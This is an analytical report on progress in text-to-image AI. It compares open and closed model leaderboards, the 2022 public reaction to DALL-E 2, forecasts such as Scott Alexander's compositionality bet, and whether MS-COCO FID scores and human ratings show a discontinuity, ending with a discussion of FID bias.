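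OpenAI had also released CLIP's weights, though it kept its image generators private, and open developers used CLIP at nearly every stage. LAION filtered its data with CLIP, and the program that selected attractive pictures also relied on it. Stable Diffusion, the main open competitor to OpenAI's generators, used CLIP's text encoder to process its prompts, which saved its developers from training one.

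Open models needed more than published methods and CLIP to match closed ones. The people who copied DALL-E in 2021 had both but lacked comparable data and computing power. By the summer of 2022, LAION had solved the data problem, and Stability AI could pay for the computing. The $600,000 cost was far beyond most hobbyists and university groups but well within the means of a startup. The improvement over the 2021 copies also came partly from latent diffusion, which was more efficient than DALL-E's method.

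### Open and closed models in 2025 and 2026

Artificial Analysis's September 2026 leaderboard allows later lags to be measured on a single scale. For closed models that had the highest rating on the board when they came out, the table lists the first open-weights model to come within ten points. A ten-point lead corresponds to a win rate of only 51%.

| Closed model | Elo | First open model within 10 points | Elo | Lag |
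|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3, September 2023 | 776 | Playground v2.5, February 2024 | 776 | 5 months |
| Midjourney v6, December 2023 | 874 | Infinity 8B, February 2025 | 874 | 14 months |
| FLUX.1 [pro], August 2024 | 890 | Qwen Image, August 2025 | 888 | 12 months |
| GPT Image 1, April 2025 | 1010 | FLUX.2 [dev], November 2025 | 1000 | 7 months |
| Seedream 4.0, September 2025 | 1028 | Qwen-Image-2.1, September 2026 | 1035 | 12 months |
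| Nano Banana Pro, November 2025 | 1100 | None by September 2026 | – | over 10 months |

The lags range from five to fourteen months and show no sign of shortening. The gap between the best open and closed models grew over the last year of the table. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 was 105 points above FLUX.2 [dev], a win rate of about 65%. In September 2026, GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst was 160 points above Qwen-Image-2.1, a win rate of about 72%. LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025), a separate leaderboard, had a similar gap of 112 points in December 2025.

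Reports since then disagree about whether the gap is narrowing. In late November 2026, Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, released Ming-Image-0.2-Design, which has six billion parameters according to TechNode's *Ant Group opens weights for Ming image model targeting design work* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Ant Group Open-Sources Ming-Image-0.2-Design*, reports that it became the top open model on Artificial Analysis, 24th overall and about 169 points behind the leader. Faisal also claims that the gap was far wider a year earlier, but the September table contradicts this.

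However, gaps from different editions of a leaderboard should be compared with care. In about June 2026, Artificial Analysis rated OpenAI's GPT Image 2 as 109 points above Nvidia's open Cosmos3 model. The same two models were 178 points apart on the September scale. The kind of prompt may matter as well. For art prompts alone, Arena (2026), formerly LMArena, rated the best open model about 200 points below the leader's 1,422 on 29 November, a gap at which the leader would win roughly three comparisons in four. The open model's rating was 86% of the leader's, but that percentage means little because Elo ratings have no meaningful zero.

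Open models do better on automatic benchmarks than in these votes. In November 2026, seven months after GPT Image 2 came out, Nvidia released the weights of an image model that is part of a larger system for visual design. 凤凰网's *英伟达开放Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (2026) reports that the full system beat GPT Image 2 on several benchmarks, including one where it scored 86.0 against 83.2, and lost on two others. But the winning scores are for the full system, not the released model alone. The licence allows only non-commercial research and evaluation, and Nvidia's reference set-up uses four H100 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

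Qwen-Image-2.1 is closer to what Stable Diffusion offered in 2022. It has seven billion parameters and can make a picture in under 30 seconds on an RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020, as Martindale (2026) reported in *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*. According to the September ratings, someone with that card could make pictures at home about as good as those from the best closed model a year earlier.

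## Public surprise in 2022 and what forecasters had expected

By November 2022, three million people were using DALL-E 2, and a picture made with a rival program had won an art prize. The public was clearly surprised, most likely because few people had seen the systems that came between the first DALL-E and DALL-E 2. The surprise then spread to millions because more people had access. Whether specialists had reason to be surprised is harder to tell, because hardly anyone had recorded a forecast of how good such pictures would be and by when.

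### The reaction

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 on 6 April 2022 and at first gave access to only 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users (OpenAI, *DALL·E now available without waitlist*, 2022). On 18 May, it began admitting up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list (Jang, *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, 2022). On 20 July, it promised to invite a million more (OpenAI, *DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022). It dropped the waiting list on 28 September, when 1.5 million users were making over 2 million images a day. By 3 November, more than 3 million users were making 4 million images a day (OpenAI, *DALL·E API now available in public beta*, 2022). Daily output had grown more than fiftyfold in half a year, from about 70,000 images among the first users.

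Midjourney, an independent lab, offered its image generator through the chat service Discord. It opened its server to everyone in July 2022 and, according to Discord, reached the server's limit of one million members within three months of ending private testing. The Decoder reported that summer that the company had about ten employees.

*Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (Murayama, Miyazaki et al., 2024) counted tweets about twelve AI tools, including the language model GPT-3. Before DALL-E 2, people posted about 100 such tweets a day in English. Interest rose in most languages after its release, and the most discussed tools reached about 10,000 tweets a day before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and overtook them. The early figure may be too low, because the team discarded tweets from before each tool's release and listed DALL-E's release date as July 2022. If the team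 used that date, it excluded the reaction to the first DALL-E in January 2021.

In late August, Jason Allen won the $300 first prize for digital art at the Colorado State Fair with a picture he had made in Midjourney. Roose (2022) reported in *An A.I.-Generated Picture Won an Art Prize. Artists Aren’t Happy* that Allen had named Midjourney on his entry, but that the two judges didn't know it was an AI program. Both said they would have given him the prize anyway. Smithsonian magazine's *Art Made With Artificial Intelligence Wins at State Fair* reports that Allen spent about 80 hours on his entry, chose from more than 900 images and edited his favourites in Photoshop.

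Artists' anger grew in December, when AI images appeared on the homepage of ArtStation, a portfolio site for professionals in film and games. PetaPixel's *Artists Stage Mass Online Protest Against AI Image Generators* (2022) reports that members filled their portfolios with a "No AI Art" sign. Within a week they had uploaded it thousands of times, according to Artnet News. PC Gamer's *World's biggest art portfolio site embroiled in user protest against AI art* reports that ArtStation offered tags artists could add to forbid AI training on their work, but didn't apply them by default. The protesters objected mainly to companies training models on their work without permission, so the protest is good evidence that professionals saw the generators as a threat but weak evidence that the quality surprised them.

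### Few forecasts from before 2022

In The Verge's *Artificial intelligence is going to make it easier than ever to fake* (2016), the computer scientist Jeff Clune guessed that photorealistic images in full HD were "years, not decades" away. His networks were then making pictures of up to 256 by 256 pixels. DALL-E 2 arrived a little over five years later and made images with about half as many pixels as full HD. The forecast was right, but it was vague enough that it would still have been right if the images had taken twice as long.

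In 2023, Clune told VentureBeat that he had also predicted in 2016 that within a few years people would be able to describe any image and have AI produce it. The Verge's article partly supports this, since it reports his idea that players might one day dictate the contents of a video game, but it gives no date for it.

Forecasting sites offer little evidence of what people expected from image generation. In February 2021, the site Metaculus ran a tournament on AI progress that included image classification, and Metaculus' *What will the value of the herein defined Image Classification Performance Index* (2021) shows that the forecasters did well. They expected the index to reach 131 two years later, and it reached 128.94. Metaculus' *When will credible sources reveal the existence of something similar to DALL-E* (2021), from May 2021, was about when a significantly bigger model would appear,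 not about the quality of the pictures.

In 2016, AI researchers answered a survey about when machines would reach various milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* grades some of these milestones, including recognising a new object after seeing one labelled picture of it and building a 3D model from a video, neither of which involves generating an image from a description.

There seems to be no numerical forecast of text-to-image quality from before 2022, so claims that specialists were surprised rest mostly on recollection. Aditya Ramesh, who led the work on the first DALL-E, told VentureBeat that he had expected DALL-E 2 to be just an update. He also said that none of his team had expected classifier-free guidance to improve the pictures so drastically. That surprise came during the work on GLIDE, well before the public saw DALL-E 2. These memories are some evidence, but after a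 success some people may exaggerate their surprise and others their foresight.

### Would DALL-E 2's faults last?

After DALL-E 2's release, people made more specific predictions, mostly about its faults. Marcus and colleagues suspected from their 14 prompts that it understood numbers and negation poorly. When they asked for a pear cut into seven pieces, only one of the ten pictures had seven. They also asked three times, in slightly different words, for a couple in evening dress caught in a downpour without umbrellas. Only 13 of the 30 pictures were right, and most of the others included an umbrella. They questioned whether DALL-E 2 was progress towards common sense and reliability, but did not predict how long its faults would last.

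Swimmer963's *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do* (2022) listed faults in the model, and the pseudonymous writer Gwern replied in *Scaling Image Generation Will Work* that known techniques and larger models would fix them. Gwern argued that DALL-E 2 was bad at anime and realistic faces because OpenAI had chosen to restrict them. OpenAI had suggested several causes for the garbled writing, and Gwern added a lack of training pictures containing text. Gwern also argued that DALL-E 2 muddled complex scenes because CLIP had rarely seen captions that described the same objects in different arrangements, and so had little reason to learn the difference. Gwern proposed replacing CLIP with a real language model to fix this.

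Most of Gwern's predictions held up. Imagen, which did use a language model, followed difficult prompts better than DALL-E 2. Gwern later reported that anime was routine by 2023 and that by mid-2026 several generators could write long passages accurately. He was judging his own predictions, but Parti's short, mostly legible signs were evidence of progress on text as early as June 2022. These results don't show that scale alone was enough, since Gwern had also proposed better text encoders and different training data. Complex scenes took longest to improve and became the subject of a bet.

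### Scott Alexander's bet

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had tried to design stained-glass windows with DALL-E 2. The pictures often had the right elements in the wrong places. Alexander expected a few months of research to solve most such problems of compositionality, which means combining the parts of a description correctly. A commenter called Vitor thought that a real solution might require general AI, and in June 2022 they agreed to bet $100 on five prompts:

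- a woman in a library, in stained glass, with a raven on her shoulder holding a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

On 1 June 2025, the best available image model, chosen by Alexander, would make ten images for each of five prompts. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the prompts, at least one image was right in every detail. Gwern would settle any disagreement.

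Alexander claimed victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google had let him try the prompts on Imagen, with robots replacing the people because Imagen would not draw humans. He judged Imagen's cat, llama and basketball images correct. Parti got two prompts right, while DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion got none. Google had announced Imagen in May, so by his count a model that could win the bet already existed when he made it.

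Readers objected that the pictures weren't quite right. Surge AI, a company that employs people to evaluate AI models, asked ten of its raters to judge the pictures. Nine accepted the best cat picture. The ten split evenly over the llama, partly because its bell looked like a globe, and none thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer. Surge AI counted only the cat as a clear success, and Alexander agreed to wait until 2025. In a separate blind comparison, 20 raters preferred Imagen on three prompts and DALL-E 2 on two, so Imagen's lead was probably smaller than Alexander's count of three to nil.

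Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* follows the prompts through three years of models.

| Date | Model | Prompts met | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen, same images | 1 of 5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
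| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement |

Alexander won the bet, but his guess of a few months was far too optimistic by Surge AI's standard. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) had a community forecast of 90%, and users of another prediction market gave 62%, but no model won the bet that year. Forecasters seem to have expected too much of 2023 after the shock of 2022, at least on this question, though they may also have underestimated how strict the judge would be.

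In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. The five prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained models on them or on similar examples. Marcus asked GPT-4o for five unusual characters on a stage, including a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander had also found that GPT-4o couldn't get a prompt about a fox reading a newspaper quite right.

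However, new failures were becoming harder to find. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025) lists 11 requests, such as a rabbit with four ears, that ChatGPT had failed three times each in November 2024. By July 2025, it failed on only four of them. Marcus predicted that clear failures of composition would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

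### Why the change seemed so sudden

The public reaction began in April 2022, although OpenAI's raters found DALL-E 2 no more realistic than GLIDE on everyday scenes. This mismatch may have more than one explanation.

Almost nobody could use DALL-E 2 in April, so people were first reacting to pictures that OpenAI and its 200 testers had chosen to share. Wider access helps explain why the reaction kept growing through the summer, as DALL-E mini, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion became available. *Perceptions and Realities of Text-to-Image Generation* (Oppenlaender, Silvennoinen and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 35 visitors to a public science event in Finland in 2022. Of the twelve who had used a text-to-image generator, seven had tried DALL-E mini, five DALL-E 2 and two Stable Diffusion. The sample is tiny and mostly students, but it suggests that being free and open to everyone mattered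 at least as much as quality.

Steady progress can also seem sudden when it crosses a threshold of usefulness. Suppose, for illustration, that the quality of a model's images follows a bell curve, and that a user needs one good enough image out of the four that DALL-E 2 returned for each prompt. If the required quality is two standard deviations above the model's average, the user succeeds about 9% of the time. If the average rises by one standard deviation, the success rate rises to about 50%, and a second increase of the same size raises it to about 94%.

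Some evidence suggests that DALL-E 2 had become useful. From July, OpenAI sold extra credits at $15 for 115 prompts and let users sell their pictures, and by November Microsoft was building the model into its design software. Allen's prize shows that a patient user could already get a picture good enough to win a competition. But nobody seems to have measured how the share of usable pictures changed from one model to the next, so we can't say when the models became useful, or whether GLIDE would have been useful too. DALL-E mini's popularity also shows that many people would use a generator even if its pictures were rarely good enough for practical work.

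The lack of public access to earlier systems explains the April reaction better. OpenAI's own timeline lists its ImageNet diffusion model and GLIDE between the two DALL-Es, but the public never had access to the full GLIDE. People who had seen nothing between the first DALL-E in January 2021 and DALL-E 2 saw fifteen months of progress at once. Some enthusiasts had seen more of it. In *The Turning Point in Image Generation*, Wang recalls Disco Diffusion, which used CLIP to steer a diffusion model, as an early sign of what was coming, though it was slow and its results were rough. The lack of access doesn't explain why insiders such as Ramesh, who had watched every step, also recalled being surprised.

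The public may also have noticed a real jump that the scores did not capture, for instance in artistic style, which OpenAI's raters did not judge. Ramesh's surprise at guidance is weak support for this, because human raters did register that improvement in the 2021 tests of GLIDE. There is also no sign of a hidden jump in prompt fidelity, since DALL-E 2 trailed GLIDE there and met none of Alexander's five prompts.

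## Whether the scores of 2016 to 2022 show a break

In December 2021, four months before the public reaction, GLIDE made the only big step by a diffusion model in the published MS-COCO scores. DALL-E 2 then improved on GLIDE's FID by slightly less than expected from the trend at the time, and raters found its pictures no more realistic than GLIDE's. The scores don't reliably show how many years ahead of the trend GLIDE's step was, because the estimate is either about two or nearly thirty depending on which earlier scores are used.

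### The MS-COCO record

The table lists FIDs on MS-COCO by the month each paper first appeared. Lower FIDs are better, and each score is lower than all the earlier ones in its column. StackGAN's score comes from *StackGAN++*, and the others come mainly from tables by Nichol and colleagues and Yu and colleagues.

| Date | Model | Type | Trained on MS-COCO | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | StackGAN | GAN | 74.05 | – |
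| November 2017 | AttnGAN | GAN | 35.49 | – |
| April 2019 | DM-GAN | GAN | 32.64 | – |
| August 2020 | DF-GAN | GAN | 21.42 | – |
| January 2021 | XMC-GAN | GAN | 9.33 | – |
| February 2021 | DALL-E | Autoregressive | – | about 28 |
| May 2021 | CogView | Autoregressive | – | 27.1 |
| November 2021 | LAFITE | GAN | 8.12 | 26.94 |
| December 2021 | GLIDE | Diffusion | – | 12.24 |
| March 2022 | Make-A-Scene | Autoregressive | 7.55 | – |
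| April 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Diffusion | – | 10.39 |
| May 2022 | Imagen | Diffusion | – | 7.27 |
| June 2022 | Parti | Autoregressive | 3.22 | 7.23 |

Make-A-Scene, from Meta, generates a map of where each thing in the picture goes, then fills it in. It also scored 11.84 without MS-COCO training, but the table omits this score because sources classify it differently. Yu and colleagues list it as an ordinary zero-shot score, but *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* lists it among scores computed after removing validation images that resemble the training data.

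The two columns have to stay separate because no fixed factor converts one into the other. Training on MS-COCO lowered LAFITE's FID by 70%, Parti's by 55% and Make-A-Scene's by 36%. *CogView2* (2022) reports a fall of only 27% for its model, from 24.0 to 17.5.

### Models trained on MS-COCO

AI Impacts' method needs an assumption about the shape of the earlier trend, and in ambiguous cases AI Impacts leans towards an exponential. For FID, that means a fall by the same percentage each year, which is a straight line on a log scale. The earlier rate and the jump are then

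r = ln(F_first / F_prev) / (years from the first model to the previous one)

jump = ln(F_prev / F_new) / r − (years from the previous model to the new one)

where F is a model's FID. Take XMC-GAN, with AttnGAN as the first model. FID fell from 35.49 to 21.42 in the 2.75 years to DF-GAN, so r = 0.505 / 2.75 = 0.184, or about 17% a year. XMC-GAN then cut it from 21.42 to 9.33, a change of 0.831 on the log scale. At the earlier rate that gain would have taken 4.5 years. It took five months, so XMC-GAN was 4.1 years ahead of the trend.

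The next table gives the jump in years for each model with at least two predecessors. A negative number means the model was behind the trend.

| Model | Log scale, from StackGAN | Log scale, from AttnGAN | Linear, from StackGAN | Linear, from AttnGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DM-GAN | −1.3 | – | −1.3 | – |
| DF-GAN | −0.1 | 5.8 | −0.7 | 4.2 |
| XMC-GAN | 2.0 | 4.1 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| LAFITE | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
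| Make-A-Scene | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Parti | 1.7 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

No model comes near ten years, and in every version of the calculation the largest jump belongs to a GAN.

Whether the scores show a break depends heavily on the starting point, and StackGAN's score is an unreliable one. The StackGAN team measured 74.05 for its full-size pictures but 33.88 after shrinking the same pictures to 64 by 64 pixels. The first caption GAN, which made only small pictures, scored 60.62. StackGAN therefore looks worse than its predecessor at full size and much better at the smaller size, although people ranked its pictures first more than 80% of the time.

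Starting from AttnGAN avoids this problem but makes DF-GAN look like a bigger jump than XMC-GAN. DF-GAN's 5.8-year jump is measured against a trend of only two models, AttnGAN and DM-GAN, whose FID scores barely differ in this data. *LAFITE* (2021) lists different scores for them, 33.10 for AttnGAN and 27.34 for DM-GAN. With these scores, DF-GAN's jump shrinks to about half a year and XMC-GAN's grows to 4.8 years, so XMC-GAN's jump is the more reliable result.

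Zhang and colleagues measured XMC-GAN's gain against a different model, OP-GAN, which had an FID of 24.70 and also learned from boxes marking where the objects are. Seshadri and Ravindran (2021), in *Multi-Tailed, Multi-Headed, Spatial Dynamic Memory Refined Text-to-Image Synthesis*, call using such boxes a "significantly easier problem setting" and leave models that do so out of their comparisons. Including OP-GAN here would not change the result for XMC-GAN, because the calculation uses only the first and last scores before the jump, and DF-GAN's score was lower than OP-GAN's.

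Parti made the other large step, cutting the record by 57%. That is slightly more than XMC-GAN's 56%, but Parti's jump in years is smaller because the trend had become steeper by then. Like XMC-GAN, Parti is not a diffusion model. The column contains no diffusion models because the GLIDE, DALL-E 2 and Imagen teams didn't report scores after training on MS-COCO. These scores therefore can't show whether diffusion broke the trend. But XMC-GAN more than halved the best FID eleven months before GLIDE, so large steps in this field didn't require diffusion.

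The evidence is better for a change of slope than for a single jump. FID fell by about 29% a year from StackGAN to DF-GAN and by about 64% a year from DF-GAN to Parti, roughly three times as fast on the log scale. The faster period began with XMC-GAN. Almost all of the progress in that period came in two steps, with small gains in the fourteen months between LAFITE's predecessor and Make-A-Scene.

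Nobody could have confirmed the faster slope on this test after 2022, because scores had little room left to improve. Yu and colleagues report that 30,000 real photographs drawn at random from MS-COCO's training set have an FID of 2.47 against the validation photographs. If that is the practical limit, even a perfect model in June 2022 would have been only about 2.9 years ahead of the trend from AttnGAN, so a ten-year discontinuity was impossible on this test.

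If one ignores the difference between the columns and looks only at the best FID reported on MS-COCO, neither GLIDE nor DALL-E 2 set a record. DALL-E 2's 10.39 was worse than the 9.33 that XMC-GAN had reached fifteen months earlier. Imagen did set a record, as *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* points out, but by only 0.28 points over Make-A-Scene. This comparison is unfair to the zero-shot models, which had a harder task, but it explains how someone following the benchmark's best scores could have seen nothing unusual in April 2022.

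### Zero-shot models

GLIDE's improvement looks large in the zero-shot column. Between DALL-E and LAFITE, the record fell from about 28 to 26.94 in nine months, so r = 0.0386 / 0.75 = 0.0515, or about 5% a year. A month after LAFITE, GLIDE cut it to 12.24, a log change of 0.789, which would have taken 15.3 years at the earlier rate. Subtracting the month leaves a jump of about 15.2 years, a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition.

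However, the result depends almost entirely on how slowly the record improved before GLIDE, and the evidence for that pace comes from three models in nine months. The next table repeats the calculation with other reasonable choices.

| Calculation | GLIDE's jump in years |
|---|---|
| Log scale, DALL-E at 28 | 15.2 |
| Linear, DALL-E at 28 | 10.3 |
| Log scale, DALL-E at 27.5 | 28.7 |
| Linear, DALL-E at 27.5 | 19.6 |
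| Log scale, without LAFITE | 5.5 |
| Log scale, at the rate of the models trained on MS-COCO | 2.1 |

*LAFITE* and *CogView2* both list DALL-E at 27.5 rather than "about 28". Using 27.5 at the start of the series nearly doubles the jump, from 15 years to 29. Leaving out LAFITE reduces the jump to 5.5 years, well below the threshold.

There is a good case for leaving LAFITE out. Its developers ran all their experiments on four graphics processors. The zero-shot version had 75 million adjustable parameters and was trained on 3.3 million image-text pairs, while DALL-E had 12 billion parameters and was trained on 250 million pairs. LAFITE's slight win over DALL-E is therefore weak evidence of how fast a large laboratory could have improved on DALL-E in the meantime. GLIDE came ten months after DALL-E and used about as much training computation, so the natural comparison is between those two.

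Whether the early scores look flat also depends on the version of FID. Ding and colleagues claimed a record for CogView on slightly blurred images. For such images, *CogView2* lists DALL-E at 28.0 and CogView at 19.4, a fall of 31% in three months. By this measure, the field was already improving quickly before GLIDE.

The last row of the table uses the trend from the other column, where FID fell by about 31% a year between AttnGAN and LAFITE. At that rate, GLIDE was only about two years ahead. AI Impacts did something similar when it lacked a long record of ship sizes and judged the steamship *Great Eastern* partly by the trend for Royal Navy ships. Those two series were more closely related, since a recent navy ship had been the largest ship in the world, whereas zero-shot scores may not improve as fast as scores after training on MS-COCO. Still, four years of data from a related test seem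 a better guide to normal progress than nine months of data from three very different models.

AI Impacts' own rules also count against calling GLIDE a discontinuity. The group does not assess a point when it expects earlier data to be missing, because an apparent jump would be uninformative. Earlier data seem to be missing here, since these tables have no zero-shot scores for the GANs of 2016 to 2020 and the column starts when the large models arrived. The 15-year jump would also fail the robustness test, because the trend behind it has so few data points.

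GLIDE's improvement was nevertheless real and large. It lowered the record by 14.7 points, far more than published scores for DALL-E differ from one another, excluding one outlier. Training data can't explain the improvement either. *Single-Transformer Latent Diffusion* (2026) argues that zero-shot FID favours models whose training data resemble MS-COCO, but GLIDE and DALL-E were trained on the same dataset.

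The models that followed GLIDE were close to the new trend. On a log-scale trend starting from DALL-E, DALL-E 2 was about two months behind, Imagen four months ahead and Parti one month behind. If Make-A-Scene's 11.84 is counted as a zero-shot record, DALL-E 2 was one month ahead. A linear trend gives similar results, with DALL-E 2 three months behind and Imagen one to two months ahead.

These numbers are small partly because the trend now includes GLIDE's step. AI Impacts is reluctant to assume much faster progress after a single jump, so one could instead keep the rate from before GLIDE. DALL-E 2 would then be 2.9 years ahead and Imagen 6.9, but both figures rely on that weak nine-month trend. On the log scale, DALL-E 2's improvement on GLIDE was about a fifth the size of GLIDE's own step and less than half the size of Imagen's.

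Stable Diffusion, the model that most people could run themselves, did not set a record. *Generating Images with Multimodal Language Models* (2023) reports a zero-shot FID of 9.22 for version 1.5, which is better than DALL-E 2's but worse than Imagen's and Parti's.

### Where the 17.89 came from

The Imagen team listed a score of 17.89 for DALL-E, which is an outlier. If that score were right, CogView and LAFITE would never have held the record, and there would be only one record before GLIDE's, too few for AI Impacts' method to produce a result. GLIDE's improvement would shrink from more than 50% to 32%, and at the rate taken from the models trained on MS-COCO, GLIDE would be only about two months ahead of the trend.

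The number is probably not an FID. *LAFITE* lists two scores for DALL-E side by side, an Inception Score of 17.90 and an FID of 27.50, and *CogView2* also gives the Inception Score as 17.9. The Imagen team's table includes LAFITE's results, so the team very likely had that paper, and someone may have copied the wrong column. Nobody seems to have confirmed this, and the number differs from the Inception Score by 0.01.

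DALL-E's paper gives another reason for doubt. Ramesh and colleagues showed the FID only in a graph and described it as "within 2 points of the best prior approach". A score of 17.89 would have beaten DF-GAN's published 21.42 by more than three points, and the researchers would surely have claimed a record.

If DALL-E scored 27.5 and was within two points of the best earlier model, DF-GAN must have scored at least 25.5 in OpenAI's tests, about four points worse than its published figure. Ramesh and colleagues computed all the scores with the DM-GAN team's program, and they may also have prepared the photographs differently from DF-GAN's developers. This discrepancy is about four times the improvement from DALL-E to LAFITE. The trend before GLIDE is therefore smaller than the differences between laboratories' scores for the same model, and any rate calculated from it is mostly noise.

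### Chaining the human ratings

Human ratings of realism provide a check that doesn't involve FID. No single study compared all the models, but one can convert the win rates between neighbouring models to Elo differences and add them up. The table shows the results for MS-COCO captions.

| Comparison | Months apart | Realism | Elo gap | Caption match | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E over DF-GAN | 6 | 90.0% | 382 | 93.3% | 458 |
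| GLIDE over DALL-E | 10 | 87% | 330 | 69% | 139 |
| DALL-E 2 over GLIDE | 4 | 48.9% | −8 | 45.3% | −33 |

The realism gaps add up to a lead of about 704 points for DALL-E 2 over DF-GAN, which would mean DALL-E 2 wins 98% of comparisons. Nearly all of that gain came by December 2021. The same is true of caption match, where DALL-E contributed most and DALL-E 2 slightly lowered the total.

The first comparison in the chain is the least reliable, because DALL-E's 90.0% counts majority votes. If the five raters voted independently, its lead was closer to 191 points than to 382, and the chain totals about 513 points. Real raters probably fall between independence and complete agreement, since they see the same flaws and tend to agree.

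The links also use slightly different versions of DALL-E. Ramesh and colleagues sampled its images at a temperature of 1.0, whereas the 87% is for images that Nichol and colleagues sampled at 0.85. At 1.0, GLIDE's win rate was 89%, which raises its lead from 330 points to 363. Both tests used CLIP to select DALL-E's best images, but not those of its opponents. This overstates DALL-E's lead over DF-GAN and understates GLIDE's lead over DALL-E, so the two errors partly cancel out in the total. The tests also used different raters, and the ties in GLIDE's tests shrink its lead.

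These faults are too small to hide a large gain at DALL-E 2, which is at most 14 points ahead of GLIDE within OpenAI's margin of error. But the faults affect how sudden GLIDE's gain looks. If DALL-E led DF-GAN by 382 points, realism had been rising by about 760 points a year, and GLIDE reached its score five months later than that trend would predict. If the lead was 191 points, the rate was about 380 points a year, and GLIDE's gain of 330 points in ten months matched it almost exactly. GLIDE doesn't stand out in either case as it does in the zero-shot scores, though a trend based on two models is no more reliable here than it was for FID.

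The chain of comparisons also uses DF-GAN rather than XMC-GAN, the best GAN of the time. XMC-GAN can be placed indirectly from a test by Yu and colleagues, in which a majority of five raters found Parti's image more realistic than XMC-GAN's in 91.7% of pairs. That is a lead of 417 points at face value, or about 210 if the raters voted independently. Nobody had raters compare Parti with DALL-E 2 on these captions. But if Parti was at least as realistic as DALL-E 2, XMC-GAN must have been at least 290 to 300 points above DF-GAN by either calculation.

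This estimate would put XMC-GAN in the same range as DALL-E, whose lead over DF-GAN was between 191 and 382 points. It combines four separate tests and could easily be off by a hundred points. It also makes XMC-GAN look better than it was, because Parti lost some comparisons by producing cartoons for captions that described photographs. But it agrees with the FID record, in which XMC-GAN made the best-supported jump before diffusion. On everyday scenes, the first DALL-E may have been no more realistic than XMC-GAN, which Google had described a month earlier.

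Outsiders could add few comparisons to this chain because they couldn't run the closed models. For *Make-A-Scene* (2022), researchers had to train their own 4-billion-parameter version of DALL-E so that raters could compare the two models' images. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the large laboratories' own tests, which used whichever rivals and settings were convenient.

By the spring of 2022, realism ratings on MS-COCO were also close to their ceiling, with Imagen about 74 points behind real photographs. At 380 points a year, about ten weeks of progress could have closed that gap.

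## What FID gets wrong, and which way it bends the trend

FID has technical faults that can move a score by several points, while the zero-shot record on MS-COCO improved by only about one point in the nine months before GLIDE. These faults don't consistently favour GANs or diffusion models. The bias is clearer where FID disagrees with human raters, and there it understates the progress of 2021 and 2022. GANs trained on MS-COCO scored nearly as well as much more realistic models, and the strong guidance that raters liked made FID worse. But DALL-E's missing fine detail also made its FID much worse, so GLIDE's improvement looked more sudden than it was.

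### The number of images

FID compares means and covariances, which researchers can only estimate from a limited number of images. A sample's mean differs slightly from the true mean, and because FID squares the difference, an error in either direction raises the score. Inception's last pooling layer represents each image with 2,048 numbers, so many small errors add up, and even a perfect generator scores above zero.

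*Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) reports that this bias is still strong with 10,000 images and that no estimator of FID can avoid it entirely. What makes it a serious problem is that it differs between models. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that the score from N images is roughly

FID_N = FID_∞ + K/N

where FID_∞ is the score with unlimited images and K depends on the generator. They computed FID at many sample sizes for DCGAN, Progressive GAN, StyleGAN and BigGAN. Plotted against 1/N, each model's scores fell on a straight line, but the slopes were very different. They also trained two DCGANs of identical design, and which of the two had the better FID depended on the number of images.

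Suppose model A has FID_∞ = 10 and K = 90,000, and model B has FID_∞ = 11 and K = 30,000. With 30,000 images each, A scores 13 and B scores 12, so B gets the better score despite its higher FID_∞. Their scores are equal at 60,000 images, and A's is lower with more images than that. Using the same number of images for both models therefore doesn't make the comparison fair.

Chong and Forsyth correct for this by computing FID at about 15 sample sizes (N) between 5,000 and 50,000, fitting a line to the scores against 1/N, and taking its value at 1/N = 0. In their tests, these lines accurately predicted the score from 100,000 images. The GLIDE, Imagen and Parti papers instead used 30,000 generated images, without extrapolating.

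Yu and colleagues list an FID of 2.47 for random training photographs from MS-COCO. These come from the same collection as the validation photographs, so with unlimited photographs the distance should be close to zero, and most of the 2.47 is probably bias.

A constant bias in FID hides progress at the end of the record, where it makes up a larger share of each score. Subtracting 2.47 from every score doubles Parti's jump among the models trained on MS-COCO, from 2.1 to 4.2 years, but barely changes GLIDE's jump in the zero-shot series, from 15.2 to 16.2 years. The bias is unlikely to be the same for every model, though, and a one-point difference in bias between DALL-E and LAFITE would account for almost all of the improvement between them.

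### Resizing and compression

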